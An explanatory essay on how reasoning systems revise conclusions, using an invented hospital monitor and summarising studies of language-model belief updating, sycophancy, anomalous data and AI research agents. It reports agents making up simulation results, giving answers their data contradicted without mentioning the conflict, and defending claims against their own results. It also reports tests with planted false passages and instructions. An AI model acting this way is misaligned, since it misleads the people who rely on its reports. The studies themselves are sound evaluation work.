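A simple monitor that computes each estimate from the latest readings alone will change its output as the readings change, but its earlier conclusions don't influence its later ones. It will give two patients with the same current readings the same estimate, even if one tested positive for bleeding an hour ago. How much this matters depends on how informative the earlier evidence was.

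### What Bayes' rule requires

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E, based on its probability beforehand (the prior) and on how likely the evidence would be if H were true and if it were false:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose the monitor puts the probability that Mrs Hale is bleeding internally at 10 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) The laboratory runs a test that is positive for 90 per cent of patients who are bleeding and 9 per cent of patients who are not, and hers is positive. Out of 1,000 patients like her, 100 are bleeding, and 90 of those test positive. 81 of the 900 who are not bleeding also test positive. So 90 of the 171 positive patients are bleeding, and the probability that she is bleeding rises to 52.6 per cent. Many people would guess about 90 per cent, because they overlook how few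 such patients are bleeding.

The laboratory then repeats the test on a fresh sample, and it comes out negative. The prior is now 52.6 per cent. A bleeding patient has a 10 per cent chance of testing negative and any other patient a 91 per cent chance, so the probability that she is bleeding falls to 10.9 per cent. This assumes that the errors of the two tests are independent, which they would not be if, for example, one of her medicines interfered with both. A monitor that used only the latest result would have applied the negative test to the original 10 per cent and arrived at 1.2 per cent.

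The rule is simpler with odds. Each result multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the probability of that result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The positive result multiplies the odds of bleeding by 10 (0.90 divided by 0.09), and the negative result multiplies them by about 0.11 (0.10 divided by 0.91). The product is the same in either order, so the order of the evidence should not matter. Some researchers measure these factors in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which a factor of 10 equals 10 decibans.

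A system can revise its conclusions without obeying Bayes' rule exactly. If the monitor had gone from 10 to 70 per cent after the positive test, it would still have revised its conclusion, but badly. The rule is useful because it gives a figure to compare with the system's.

### When a conclusion proves false

Some systems, such as the rule engine, accept statements outright instead of giving them probabilities. Suppose such a system accepts that Mrs Hale takes a drug (p), and that if she takes it, her pulse is below 100 (if p then q). It concludes that her pulse is below 100 (q). Then her pulse turns out to be 130.

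By modus ponens, the two premises imply q. But the rule doesn't determine whether the system should go on accepting q, stop accepting that Mrs Hale takes the drug, or stop accepting that the drug has this effect. The philosopher Gilbert Harman made this point in *Change in View* (1986). He argued that logic is about which propositions imply which, and that its rules are not instructions for changing one's beliefs, which is what reasoning is about. So a perfect score on a test of modus ponens would not tell us how a system responds to the evidence of Mrs Hale's pulse.

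#### The AGM theory

The best-known theory of how to change accepted beliefs comes from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, and people call it AGM after their initials. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, give an account of it. Let K be everything an agent accepts, including all the logical consequences. There are three ways to change K:

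- *Expansion*, K + a, adds a and whatever then follows, even if the result is contradictory.
- *Contraction*, K − a, removes a, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- *Revision*, K * a, adds a and keeps the result consistent.

Revision can be built from contraction and expansion: K * a = (K − not-a) + a. The agent first removes whatever conflicts with the new belief a, then adds a.

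In the example, the new belief is that Mrs Hale's pulse is *not* below 100. Adding it by expansion would leave the system with a contradiction, so the system must first contract by q. Deleting q alone isn't enough, because the two premises would still imply it, so the system must also delete at least one of them.

Under the guiding principle of minimal change, the system should keep as much of K as possible. It should not change its beliefs about Mrs Hale's age or blood group, and it should usually give up only one of the two premises if that is enough. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) points out that revision is the same as expansion when the new information conflicts with nothing in K.

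But minimal change does not determine which of the two premises to give up. In AGM, that depends on a ranking of how firmly the agent holds each belief. A hospital might rank established pharmacology above a note in the file, so the system would conclude that Mrs Hale had not taken her pills. AGM revision also always accepts the new information, so the system would have to decide whether the pulse reading is faulty before revising.

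No real system can store K, which is infinite, and Almeida and Casals note that exact revision is intractable in the worst case. Practical programs therefore work from a finite list of basic beliefs. Minimal change is also hard to achieve by retraining a neural network, because learning new examples tends to disturb what the network has already learned. In *The Boltzmann Machine*, Blanchette (2017) compared retraining a small network with logical theories of belief revision. He used pseudo-rehearsal, in which the network trains on examples it generates itself while learning the new ones.

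#### A machine that recorded its reasons

Before AGM, the computer scientist Jon Doyle had built a program that withdrew its own conclusions. His truth maintenance system of the late 1970s recorded which beliefs supported which. Doyle (1983), in *Some Theories of Reasoned Assumptions*, writes such reasons in the form "A without B gives C", meaning that if A holds and B does not, the system should adopt C. For the monitor, one reason might be "fast pulse, without recent exercise, gives possible bleeding". A truth maintenance system would use it like this:

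1. Mrs Hale's pulse is fast, and nothing in the file mentions exercise. The system adopts "possible bleeding" and records why.
2. From "possible bleeding" it infers "needs a doctor", and records that too.
3. A nurse enters that Mrs Hale has just climbed the stairs. The recorded reason no longer applies, so the system withdraws "possible bleeding".
4. It then checks whatever rested on that conclusion. "Needs a doctor" goes as well, unless there is another reason for it, such as low blood pressure.

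The nurse changed one entry and the system worked out what else had to change, so it did revise its conclusions. Its records of which beliefs support which are higher-order states, but step 1 does not require such states. For example, a monitor could follow Bayes' rule while storing only the probability of bleeding. One might even say that Doyle's program took its premises to support its conclusions, as Boghossian requires, though he would probably regard the records as one more automatic mechanism.

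Recorded reasons do not always settle what to believe. Doyle considered one rule for assuming that Republicans are not pacifists and another for assuming that Quakers are. For a Quaker who is a Republican, either conclusion satisfies one rule and blocks the other. He looked for ways to tolerate such conflicts instead of requiring the system to resolve them.

### Designing the test

A neural network has no list of reasons that an engineer could read, so she has to vary the evidence and see how the conclusion responds. She can start with the case where Mrs Hale has tested positive and the right estimate is 52.6 per cent, then change one thing at a time.

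| Change | Correct estimate | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| *Graded strength:* replace the test with a weaker one, whose positive result is only three times likelier if she is bleeding | 25 per cent | The estimate rises about as much as for the strong test |
| *Irrelevant addition:* mention that she has moved to another bed | 52.6 per cent | The estimate shifts when anything is added |
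| *Retracted premise:* the laboratory reports that the positive result belonged to another patient | 10 per cent | The estimate stays well above 10 |
| *Reordered evidence:* give the negative result first and the positive one second | 10.9 per cent | The estimate depends on which result came first |
| *Social pressure:* a user says "I don't think that's right" and gives no reason | 52.6 per cent | The estimate moves towards the user's view |

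Language models can give different answers to the same question, so she should run each version many times and check whether the answers shift more between versions than they do when nothing has changed.

Often nobody knows the correct likelihoods. The engineer can then use a method from *BASIL* (2025). She asks the model for its prior, for the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and for its posterior. She then calculates what the posterior should be from the first three answers. A mismatch shows that the model updated inconsistently, but a model with absurd likelihoods could still pass this test.

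### How well language models weigh evidence

The results from 2025 were mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, among models trained only to predict text, larger and more capable ones updated more consistently. But *AutoDiscovery* (2025) reports a case of prior neglect, in which a model's earlier opinion had no apparent effect on its later one. The model initially had high confidence in a hypothesis. After researchers gave it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its confidence dropped to 0.51, as if it had started with no opinion. An explicit Bayesian calculation combining its prior with the same evidence gave 0.74.

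In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged a defendant's guilt as the evidence came in, and telling them to follow Bayes' rule didn't fix such problems. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights. The larger ones were better at inferring a hidden quantity from a series of observations, but this did not reliably make them better at predicting what would happen next.

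Reasoning models do much better when the task is to calculate. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented small scientific worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The proteins were fictional, so a model could not have memorised the answers. In each of 40 runs, the model received a prior and the exact probabilities linking classes to results. It then chose experiments and, after seeing each result, stated a probability for every class.

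Without reasoning mode, all five models gave probabilities far from those given by Bayes' rule after a few experiments. Three of the models could also run with reasoning, which made their probabilities almost exactly right, and their remaining errors were in arithmetic. In a harder version, where the likelihoods could only be estimated by simulation, models' responses identified the need for a simulation, but the models could not run one, and some made up results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as an ideal Bayesian.

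Filbry and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities were consistent with one another. If someone gives a 60 per cent chance to one outcome and 50 per cent to the only alternative, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each, for 60p and 50p, and only one bet will pay out £1. The customer loses 10p whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. When each question came in a separate conversation, more than half the sets of answers allowed a Dutch book for nearly every model and rule of probability tested. When the questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. So these models can keep their probabilities consistent when their earlier answers are in the same conversation, but they don't seem to keep one stable set of probabilities across conversations.

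#### Judging what real evidence is worth

A doctor rarely knows the exact likelihoods and has to judge how much weight to give a finding. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested how language models make this kind of judgment, using 96,000 real biological hypotheses. One example is the hypothesis that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in one line of cancer cells. The models received up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each result they estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true.

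On average, every model became more confident in a hypothesis after supporting results and less confident after opposing ones, and its confidence changed little after inconclusive ones. This is good evidence that the content of the results affected the models' conclusions. However, all the models overreacted. Igoe and colleagues measured this by comparing the size of each update with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Updates of the right size would score 1, and updates that were too large would score less than 1. Qwen3, an open model, scored 0.13 without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large in decibans. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better, but not as well as a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to give accurate probabilities, which scored 0.89.

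For Mrs Hale, a score of 0.5 would mean that the monitor treats a test worth 10 decibans as if it were worth 20. Its estimate of the chance that she is bleeding would jump from 10 per cent to about 92 per cent, instead of 52.6 per cent. One such answer could be bad luck, but the error shows up over many patients, when only about half of those whose estimates jumped to 92 per cent turn out to be bleeding.

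The order of the results made some difference too. One of the trained versions gave earlier results about 1 deciban of extra weight, enough to move a probability from 50 to 56 per cent. Letting models reason first reduced this bias by about half a deciban. Accuracy did not guarantee consistency. Igoe and colleagues found that the trained version with the most accurate forecasts was also the most sensitive to order.

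Together with the protein experiment, this suggests that current reasoning models can apply Bayes' rule when given the likelihoods, but have more trouble judging the likelihoods on their own. This weakness can make them overreact to evidence, but they still revise their conclusions in response to it.

### After a premise is withdrawn

A truth maintenance system stops using a premise as soon as someone withdraws it. With a language model, the old premise usually remains in the conversation, along with the statement that it no longer holds.

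*Lost with a Map* (2026) measured how much influence a premise keeps after it has been replaced. The researchers built 214 pairs of dialogues for each of eight models. In one dialogue a stated value was still current, and in the other a later value had replaced it. They then hid that value from the model and measured how far the model's support for it dropped. The average drop was 14.66 on their scale when the value was current and 6.31 when it had been replaced. All eight models relied on the value less once it was out of date. Hiding the only mention of a value lowers support for it anyway, so the 6.31 drop doesn't mean that the models kept giving the old answer. The engineer should check the monitor's decision as well as its score, because a withdrawn test result could leave an estimate slightly too high without setting off the alarm.

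Withdrawn premises do more harm when the model has already written out its reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested models that had to continue from an outdated chain of thought, although their documents now supported a different answer. Every model repeated the outdated conclusion in 65.6 to 87.0 per cent of its answers. Larger models did only a little better. Requesting the answer in a separate call, instead of letting the model continue from the old text, helped much more. On one set of questions, this raised the share of gpt-oss-20b's answers that followed the evidence from 24 to 78 per cent.

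The models could evidently use the new evidence, since the same model often did so when the answer came separately. An engineer who tested the monitor only with fresh questions would miss this failure, so she should also withdraw a test result after the monitor has written its note and check whether the next note is based on the remaining evidence or on the old conclusion.

### Stored knowledge against supplied text

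Some of the text a language model receives will contradict facts it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this context-memory conflict and distinguishes it from contradictions between two supplied texts and from inconsistencies within what the model has stored.

A model that always kept its stored facts couldn't learn that the hospital had changed a dose last week, but one that always adopted what a supplied text said would accept any forged document. It makes sense for a model to accept new text more readily about facts that change, but models have tended to do the reverse. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes work in which a fact's changeability was the most consistent sign that a supplied text would not change the model's answer.

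Lai and Huang (2026) tested both kinds of mistake in *FutureBench* with 3,629 questions about news events. They first asked each model the question without a passage, to find out what it knew. Then they supplied a short passage that supported the right answer, a planted wrong answer or neither. One question was whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, and the false passage named Julian Castro. The model o4-mini answered correctly without a passage. It also answered correctly with the false passage when told to use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed. When told to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or decline to answer, it said Castro.

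This was typical. On events from before the models' training ended, telling the models to check the passage raised o4-mini's rate of adopting the false answer from 33.9 to 87.0 per cent, and GPT-5.1's from 42.7 to 74.8. It also made the models decline to answer more often when the passage was true, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages fell from 92.3 to 62.5 per cent. Further comparisons suggested that the harm came from giving the passage priority, not from checking it. Warning the models that passages might mislead and telling them to put their own knowledge first recovered at least 82.5 per cent of the lost answers and hardly affected their use of true passages.

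The evidence was the same each time, so these changes were not responses to new evidence about the event. They may still have been reasonable, since an instruction to answer from a source suggests that the source is reliable, and a model can follow the instruction without accepting what the source says. To test whether the model had revised its conclusion or only followed the instruction, an engineer could remove the instruction afterwards and see whether the model still uses the claim. Adopting a false answer is also not a failure when the model has no other information about the subject, much as a person with only one newspaper would rely on it. For events after its training, GPT-5.1 adopted 92 per cent of the false answers even under the ordinary instructions.

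Stored knowledge can also interfere less directly. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects with invented ones, keeping the logic of each text intact. All nine models did worse at reasoning about the invented versions, with drops of up to 15.7 per cent on some kinds of question. They rarely gave the real-world answers from memory, so familiar material seems to make reasoning easier for them, as it does for people, rather than letting them answer by recall alone.

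### Giving way without evidence

Sycophancy here means giving way to a user who offers no evidence. A common test is to object after a model answers a question. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, cite an earlier finding that asking only "are you sure?" reversed 46 per cent of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Rates vary widely between models. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), an objection with no content overturned 0.8 per cent of one small open model's correct answers, 10.7 per cent of another's and 38.6 per cent of a third's.

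Abandoning a correct answer because someone sounds doubtful is a more serious problem for step 2 than overreaction, because the change isn't caused by evidence. In a single conversation, it can be impossible to tell whether a model is responding to evidence or to the other person's doubt.

The direction of a model's changes gives some evidence of whether it is checking its work. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, the share of correct answers that become wrong after an objection, from progressive sycophancy, the share of wrong answers that become correct. Suppose the monitor's language model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user objects to every answer. If it then changes 24 of the correct answers to wrong ones and 6 of the 20 wrong answers to correct ones, both rates are 30 per cent, so the objections had the same effect whether or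 not the model was right. If it instead changed 2 of the correct answers and 14 of the wrong ones, it probably checked its work in response to the objections, which is sensible even though the user offered no evidence.

*FIGS* (2026) criticises the benchmark SycEval for counting both yielding to pressure and accepting a valid correction as sycophancy. SycEval's objections come in four increasing strengths: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification, and an invented citation. The last two at least look like evidence, so a model that changes its answer in response to them may be gullible rather than sycophantic.

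#### Separating pressure from doubt

A model may also change its answer because it was unsure to begin with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the rate of changed answers reflects both the user's influence and how firmly the model held its answer. For example, suppose an objection has the same influence on two models, dividing the odds each gives its answer by four. A model that was 60 per cent confident drops to 27 per cent and switches, while one that was 90 per cent confident drops to 69 per cent and keeps its answer. This may help explain the finding in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) that models gave way more often when their first answer was wrong. Writing a chain of thought protected correct answers more than wrong ones.

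How often a model gives way also depends on how the objection is worded. Gupta and colleagues noticed that some of SycEval's objections named an alternative answer ("I think the answer is B") and others did not. When they held everything else fixed, naming an answer made the models follow the user 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often. Part of this increase could be reasonable, since a user's opinion is some evidence if the user is often right. Moving an instruction about the reply's format from the objection to the original question raised one model's rate of giving way by 19 points and lowered another's by 7.8, on the same questions. Most of these experiments used small open models, so the rates are a poor guide to the newest systems, but the same measurement problems apply to any model.

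To test the monitor, the engineer could have a doctor object in two ways. The doctor could say only "I don't think she's bleeding," or he could add that Mrs Hale has just climbed the stairs and that her blood pressure is steady. If the estimate falls equally in both cases, the monitor is responding to the doctor's disagreement and not to his reasons. The estimate should fall further when he gives the reasons, and it should also fall if a sensor reports the same two facts and no doctor objects.

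## Testing whether it rejects bad data for good reason

New evidence can be wrong. The doctor who says Mrs Hale has just climbed the stairs may have confused her with the woman in the next bed, and a loose electrode can produce a false pulse reading. Step 1 of the five-step argument therefore also requires a reasoner to reject anomalous data, which are observations that conflict with what it otherwise has good grounds to accept.

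It is easy to reject data for bad reasons, and people often do. Someone who throws out every result that contradicts his theory will never find out that the theory is false. A test therefore has to examine why the system rejected data, as well as whether it did.

### How people respond to anomalous data

Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, collected cases of scientists, other adults and schoolchildren who encountered data that contradicted their beliefs, and sorted their responses into seven kinds. The table applies these kinds to a monitor that has recorded a pulse of about 80 all night, has concluded that Mrs Hale's heart is fine, and now receives a reading of 240.

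| Response | An example from Chinn and Brewer | What the monitor would do with the 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Palaeontologists at a conference on mass extinctions never mentioned the iridium that suggested a meteor impact | Carry on as if the reading had not arrived |
| Reject them | Pupils saw meters show equal current on both sides of a bulb, and said "the apparatus is bust" | Conclude that the electrode is loose |
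| Exclude them from the theory's scope | Children who thought that blocks balance in the middle called the unevenly weighted ones impossible and stopped worrying about them | Treat the reading as a matter for the maintenance staff |
| Hold them in abeyance | Newtonian astronomers assumed that they would explain Mercury's odd orbit eventually | Keep the reading on file and wait for more |
| Reinterpret them | Scientists who doubted the meteor said that the iridium had seeped down from the limestone above | Accept that her heart raced, but count it as a brief and harmless episode |
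| Change the theory at its edges | An opponent of Galileo admitted that the moon has mountains, but enclosed them in a transparent crystal sphere | Conclude that her heart is fine except when she turns over |
| Change the theory | Chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape in burning, for Lavoisier's oxygen | Conclude that she has a dangerous rhythm and call a doctor |

*An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) tested the list on people and then added an eighth response, uncertainty about whether the data are valid.

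People who reject data can say what is wrong with them, while people who ignore data do not try to. The difference is often small. Chinn and Brewer describe undergraduates whose chemistry experiments gave correct results that contradicted their expectations. Forty-five per cent said the data were wrong, but only about half of those could name a specific fault.

Having a reason to reject data isn't enough either. A person who rejects data for a good reason also accepts them once that reason turns out to be false. Most astronomers at first dismissed Galileo's observations as artefacts of his telescope. That was a definite reason, and a fair one to raise about a new instrument. They could have checked it by pointing the telescope at a distant building and then walking over to look. Whether they were reasoning or being dogmatic depends on whether they would have accepted the observations if the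 check had shown that the telescope was accurate.

#### Kuhn on patience

Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), argued that scientists should be quite patient with anomalies. In a passage quoted by Chinn and Brewer, he says that "there are always some discrepancies", and that normal scientific work usually resolves even the stubborn ones. A scientist who abandoned every theory at its first failure would soon have none left. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn mention a case study in which Michael Faraday did well by trying to confirm an idea early on and to disconfirm it later.

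Waiting for an existing theory to explain an anomaly doesn't always work. Astronomers waited for a Newtonian explanation of Mercury's orbit, but explaining it took Einstein's theory of gravity. But an oddity in the orbit of Uranus had earlier led astronomers to discover Neptune, without any change to Newton's theory. Nobody could have told the two cases apart from the size of the discrepancy alone. Chinn and Brewer, drawing partly on Kuhn, say that scientists often change theories only after a series of anomalies that some alternative seems to explain better.

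Repeated rejections of contradictory data are better evidence of dogmatism than a single rejection, which is poor evidence. In experiments, Michael Gorman told people trying to discover a rule that data contradicting their hypothesis had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. They often rejected the contradictory data, apparently assuming that it belonged to the faulty 20 per cent. That could be sensible for one result if the hypothesis was well supported. But three independent results would all be wrong only 0.8 per cent of the time, so dismissing all three would require a very strong case for the hypothesis.

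### Noticing an odd reading

Before the monitor can reject a reading for a reason, it has to notice that something is odd. Suppose its last five readings are 80, 82, 81, 79 and 240. (These numbers and those in the next calculation are invented.)

A common method is the z-score, which is a reading's distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings spread. Engineers often flag any reading with a z-score above 3. Here the mean is 112.4 and the standard deviation is 71.3, so the reading of 240 has a z-score of (240 − 112.4) / 71.3 = 1.79, and the monitor accepts it.

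The 240 got through because it was included in both the mean and the standard deviation. It pulled the mean far above the other four readings and greatly increased the standard deviation. In a set of five, no reading can score more than 1.79, however extreme it is, so a reading of 24,000 would get through too. The highest possible score among n readings is (n − 1)/√n, which first exceeds 3 when n is 11.

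The median resists this, because one wild value barely moves it. The median of the five readings is 81. Their distances from it are 1, 1, 0, 2 and 159, and the median of those distances is 1. Statisticians call this the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The modified z-score uses it in place of the standard deviation:

0.6745 × (240 − 81) / 1 = 107

The factor 0.6745 makes the score comparable with an ordinary z-score when the readings follow a bell curve. A common cut-off is 3.5, so the monitor now flags the 240.

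It would also flag a reading of 87, which is an ordinary pulse. With the other four readings unchanged, an 87 would score about 4.0 because those four are so close together. The score measures only how far a reading is from the others, not why it differs.

### Working out what caused it

The reading of 240 might come from a faulty sensor or from a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Suppose that at any moment the chance of a sensor fault is 1 per cent and the chance of such a rhythm is 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that a faulty sensor produces a reading like this 5 per cent of the time, and the rhythm does so 50 per cent of the time.

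In 100,000 such moments there would be 1,000 faults and 100 dangerous rhythms, and 50 of each would produce a reading like this. The two explanations are equally probable because faults are ten times as common but a dangerous rhythm is ten times as likely to produce the reading. A monitor that deleted the 240 as an obvious outlier would delete evidence of a real emergency half the time.

Suppose a second device, a sensor on Mrs Hale's finger, also reads 240. It would do so 90 per cent of the time if she had the rhythm, and 1 per cent of the time if the first sensor were faulty. That leaves 45 of the 50 rhythms and an average of 0.5 of the 50 faults, so the rhythm is now about 99 per cent probable. If the second device did not read 240, the probability of the rhythm would fall to about 9 per cent. The monitor could then reasonably conclude that the first sensor was faulty, though a 9 per cent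 chance of a dangerous rhythm is still reason enough to send a nurse.

This is Bayes' rule again, applied to the source of the evidence. The calculation assumes that there are no other explanations and that the devices fail independently. If both ran off the same damaged cable, the second reading of 240 would add very little evidence.

### Filters and judgements

An engineer can make the monitor discard the 240 without it working any of this out. The simplest way is a fixed filter, such as a line of code that deletes every reading above 220. Her reason for the filter is that an adult's heart hardly ever beats that fast at rest. The filter does not use that reason, and would delete the 240 even after the second device had confirmed it.

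Such a policy can still be accurate, even though it also rejects the real discoveries. The physicist Richard Muller, whom Chinn and Brewer quote, says that a scientist who dismisses all claims of great new discoveries out of hand will be right 95 per cent of the time.

The filter counts as reasoning by Kornblith's standard, but so does a burglar alarm. If the engineer writes the filter into a rule engine as "if a reading is above 220, it is faulty", the engine infers by modus ponens that this reading is faulty. That may count as inference by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard, but applying an inference rule is a different part of step 1 from weighing evidence. The engine still has no way to weigh evidence about whether the reading is faulty.

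A network trained on records full of stray spikes may give any single spike very little weight, so a reading of 240 may barely change its estimate of danger. In Chinn and Brewer's terms, this looks like ignoring the data. The network would be doing more than that if it also had a state that tracked whether the sensor was working. The engineer could look for such a state with a probe, then push it towards "working" and see whether the same reading now raised the estimate. If it did, the network would have drawn something like a conclusion about the sensor and used it, which is the kind of dependence Smithies's causal account requires.

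Step 1 requires only that the system base its judgement on a reason and withdraw the judgement if that reason fails. The monitor would conclude that the electrode was loose because the finger sensor still read 80. If the finger sensor then jumped to 240 as well, the monitor would accept the electrode's reading after all and call a doctor. This resembles how Valaris describes ruling out possibilities, except that it leaves out his requirements about control and criticism.

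Boghossian and Pettit would also require the monitor to take the finger sensor's 80 as support for its conclusion, or to be able to consider the link between the two. A nurse could challenge that link by pointing out that finger sensors are unreliable on cold hands. If the monitor checked this against earlier patients and then relied less on the sensor when a patient's hands were cold, that would be some of the evidence Pettit's standard requires.

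#### Bad data that look normal

An engineer who tests the monitor only with extreme values can't tell whether it judges readings or just filters out outliers, so she should also include bad readings that look ordinary. Suppose a nurse reports that the electrodes were on the wrong patient from 2:00 to 2:10, and the monitor recorded a steady 80 throughout that time. A filter for outliers would keep those readings, while a system that judges readings by their source would drop them and recalculate. The case also tests for dogmatism, because the bad readings supported the monitor's existing conclusion.

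In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted obvious and hidden errors in tables of real data, then asked language models questions that they could answer correctly only by dealing with the errors. Some errors were outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220. Others were contradictions between entries, such as a journey that ended before it began. The potassium result that did not fit a steady pulse would be another such contradiction, because each figure is believable on its own.

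The prompts told the models to watch for every type of error. When o4-mini could write and run code, it answered all the questions correctly on clean tables, 83.3 per cent on tables with outliers, and 41.1 per cent on tables with contradictions. Gu and colleagues noticed that models with code could apply generic routines, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without necessarily finding out what was wrong. With code, o4-mini got 67.6 per cent of questions right when the proper response was to drop a row, but 44.8 per cent when it had to work out the correct value from other entries. This is roughly what one would expect if it were better at filtering out bad data than at judging what was wrong with it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are probably out of date, but it would still be useful to compare the two kinds of error in a newer system.

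### AI agents that do scientific work

Some language models now work as research agents, which plan experiments, run them with software or instruments, and report conclusions. Their work gives them many chances to respond badly to contrary evidence.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran such agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific fields. In one task, the agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a simulated sample by adding reagents and seeing what changed colour or settled out. The researchers took a sample of the runs, labelled each step of the agent's written record as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, change of belief and so on, and traced how the steps were connected.

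In 68 per cent of these records, the agent gathered a result and did not use it. In 71 per cent it never changed a belief, and in just 26 per cent it revised one because a result had refuted it. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents carry out scientific procedures without the habits that make science self-correcting.

Some of those figures make the problem look worse than it is. An agent that follows a standard procedure may have no belief that needs changing, and agents left evidence unused more often in routine work (82 per cent) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60 per cent), though 60 per cent is still high. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the labelling, but it agreed closely with human experts on the 25 records used to check it. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, all from 2024 or 2025.

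#### Reversing the evidence

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) used newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, and did not have to rely on what the agents wrote. They took 18 biological questions that data could settle, such as which type of cell a gene is most active in. They then edited the data, either removing the evidence for the right answer or reversing it to support a different one.

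The Claude agents were 95 per cent accurate with the original data and 83 per cent accurate with no data. When the evidence contradicted the original answer, they followed the evidence in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data but still gave that gene as its answer, calling it "the only option left".

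Keeping the original answer could be good reasoning, since a biologist who saw a familiar gene active in the wrong cells might well suspect the data. But she would say so, and most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Even when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary, the agents followed them only 67 per cent of the time. The agents may still have detected a problem. When asked whether the data supported their answer, they claimed full support in only 13 per cent of the runs that kept the original answer, compared with 84 per cent of those that followed the reversed data.

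The agents could analyse the data well enough. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code, which stopped the models from using most of what they already knew. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent. So the failures seem to come mainly from prior knowledge overriding the evidence. Dogmatic and well-informed scientists both let prior knowledge override evidence, so it matters whether the agent gives a reason.

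#### Other people's errors and one's own

An agent may be better at rejecting someone else's false claim. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) had agents look for a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by the timing of the light they produce in a simulated detector. In five runs, the instructions included a false hint that electrons produce the larger share of early light. All five agents computed the share, found that the hint was wrong, and said so.

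One of the five then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and defended it with claims its own results contradicted. It wrote that the muons' light was naturally spread over 10 to 15 billionths of a second, but its own table gave a spread of 6.7 billionths at the nearest distance. Eulig found similar defences in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini models. With so few runs, and one person classifying them, the study shows that this happens but not how often.

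Eulig proposes testing an agent's explanation by deriving what it predicts in a situation that the agent did not use to support it, then checking whether the prediction holds. This test would also work on a ward. If the monitor's explanation for the 240 is a loose electrode, pressing the electrode down should bring the reading back to 80. A wrong explanation may still pass, but one that fails needs review before anyone acts on it.

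#### Recording what each belief rests on

Some researchers try to make contrary evidence harder to lose track of. *EvoSCM* (2026) addresses the problem that an agent's beliefs are often scattered through pages of free text, so nobody can trace which of them a failed prediction counts against. It instead keeps several rival causal models that each make definite predictions. The protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) ties every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence, much as Doyle's program recorded its reasons.

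An agent can keep good records and still favor its initial hypotheses. Under that protocol, every hypothesis that the agent initially rated above 0.7 ended up supported. Its confident guesses may have been good, or it may have given contrary evidence too little weight. Testing it on problems where the obvious hypothesis is false could show which.

An agent's objective may also affect how it treats anomalous data. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that an agent with a single fixed objective is likely to discard anomalous results instead of questioning the objective. This is plausible for the monitor, which would have learned to treat a lone 240 as noise if its makers had rewarded it only for avoiding false alarms.

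### Misleading documents

A hospital's language model will also receive bad data as text. A test needs true documents as well as false ones, as in Lai and Huang's experiment. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval*, mixed useful evidence with misleading statements and planted instructions, and counted a success only when the model used the evidence and resisted the rest. A small model with 4 billion weights succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time, and special training raised this only to 26.5 per cent.

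Small models do badly even with only one false passage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models on passages with a planted wrong answer. When the models answered at all, 59.6 per cent of their answers repeated the planted one, and only 4.3 per cent gave the right answer from the model's own knowledge.

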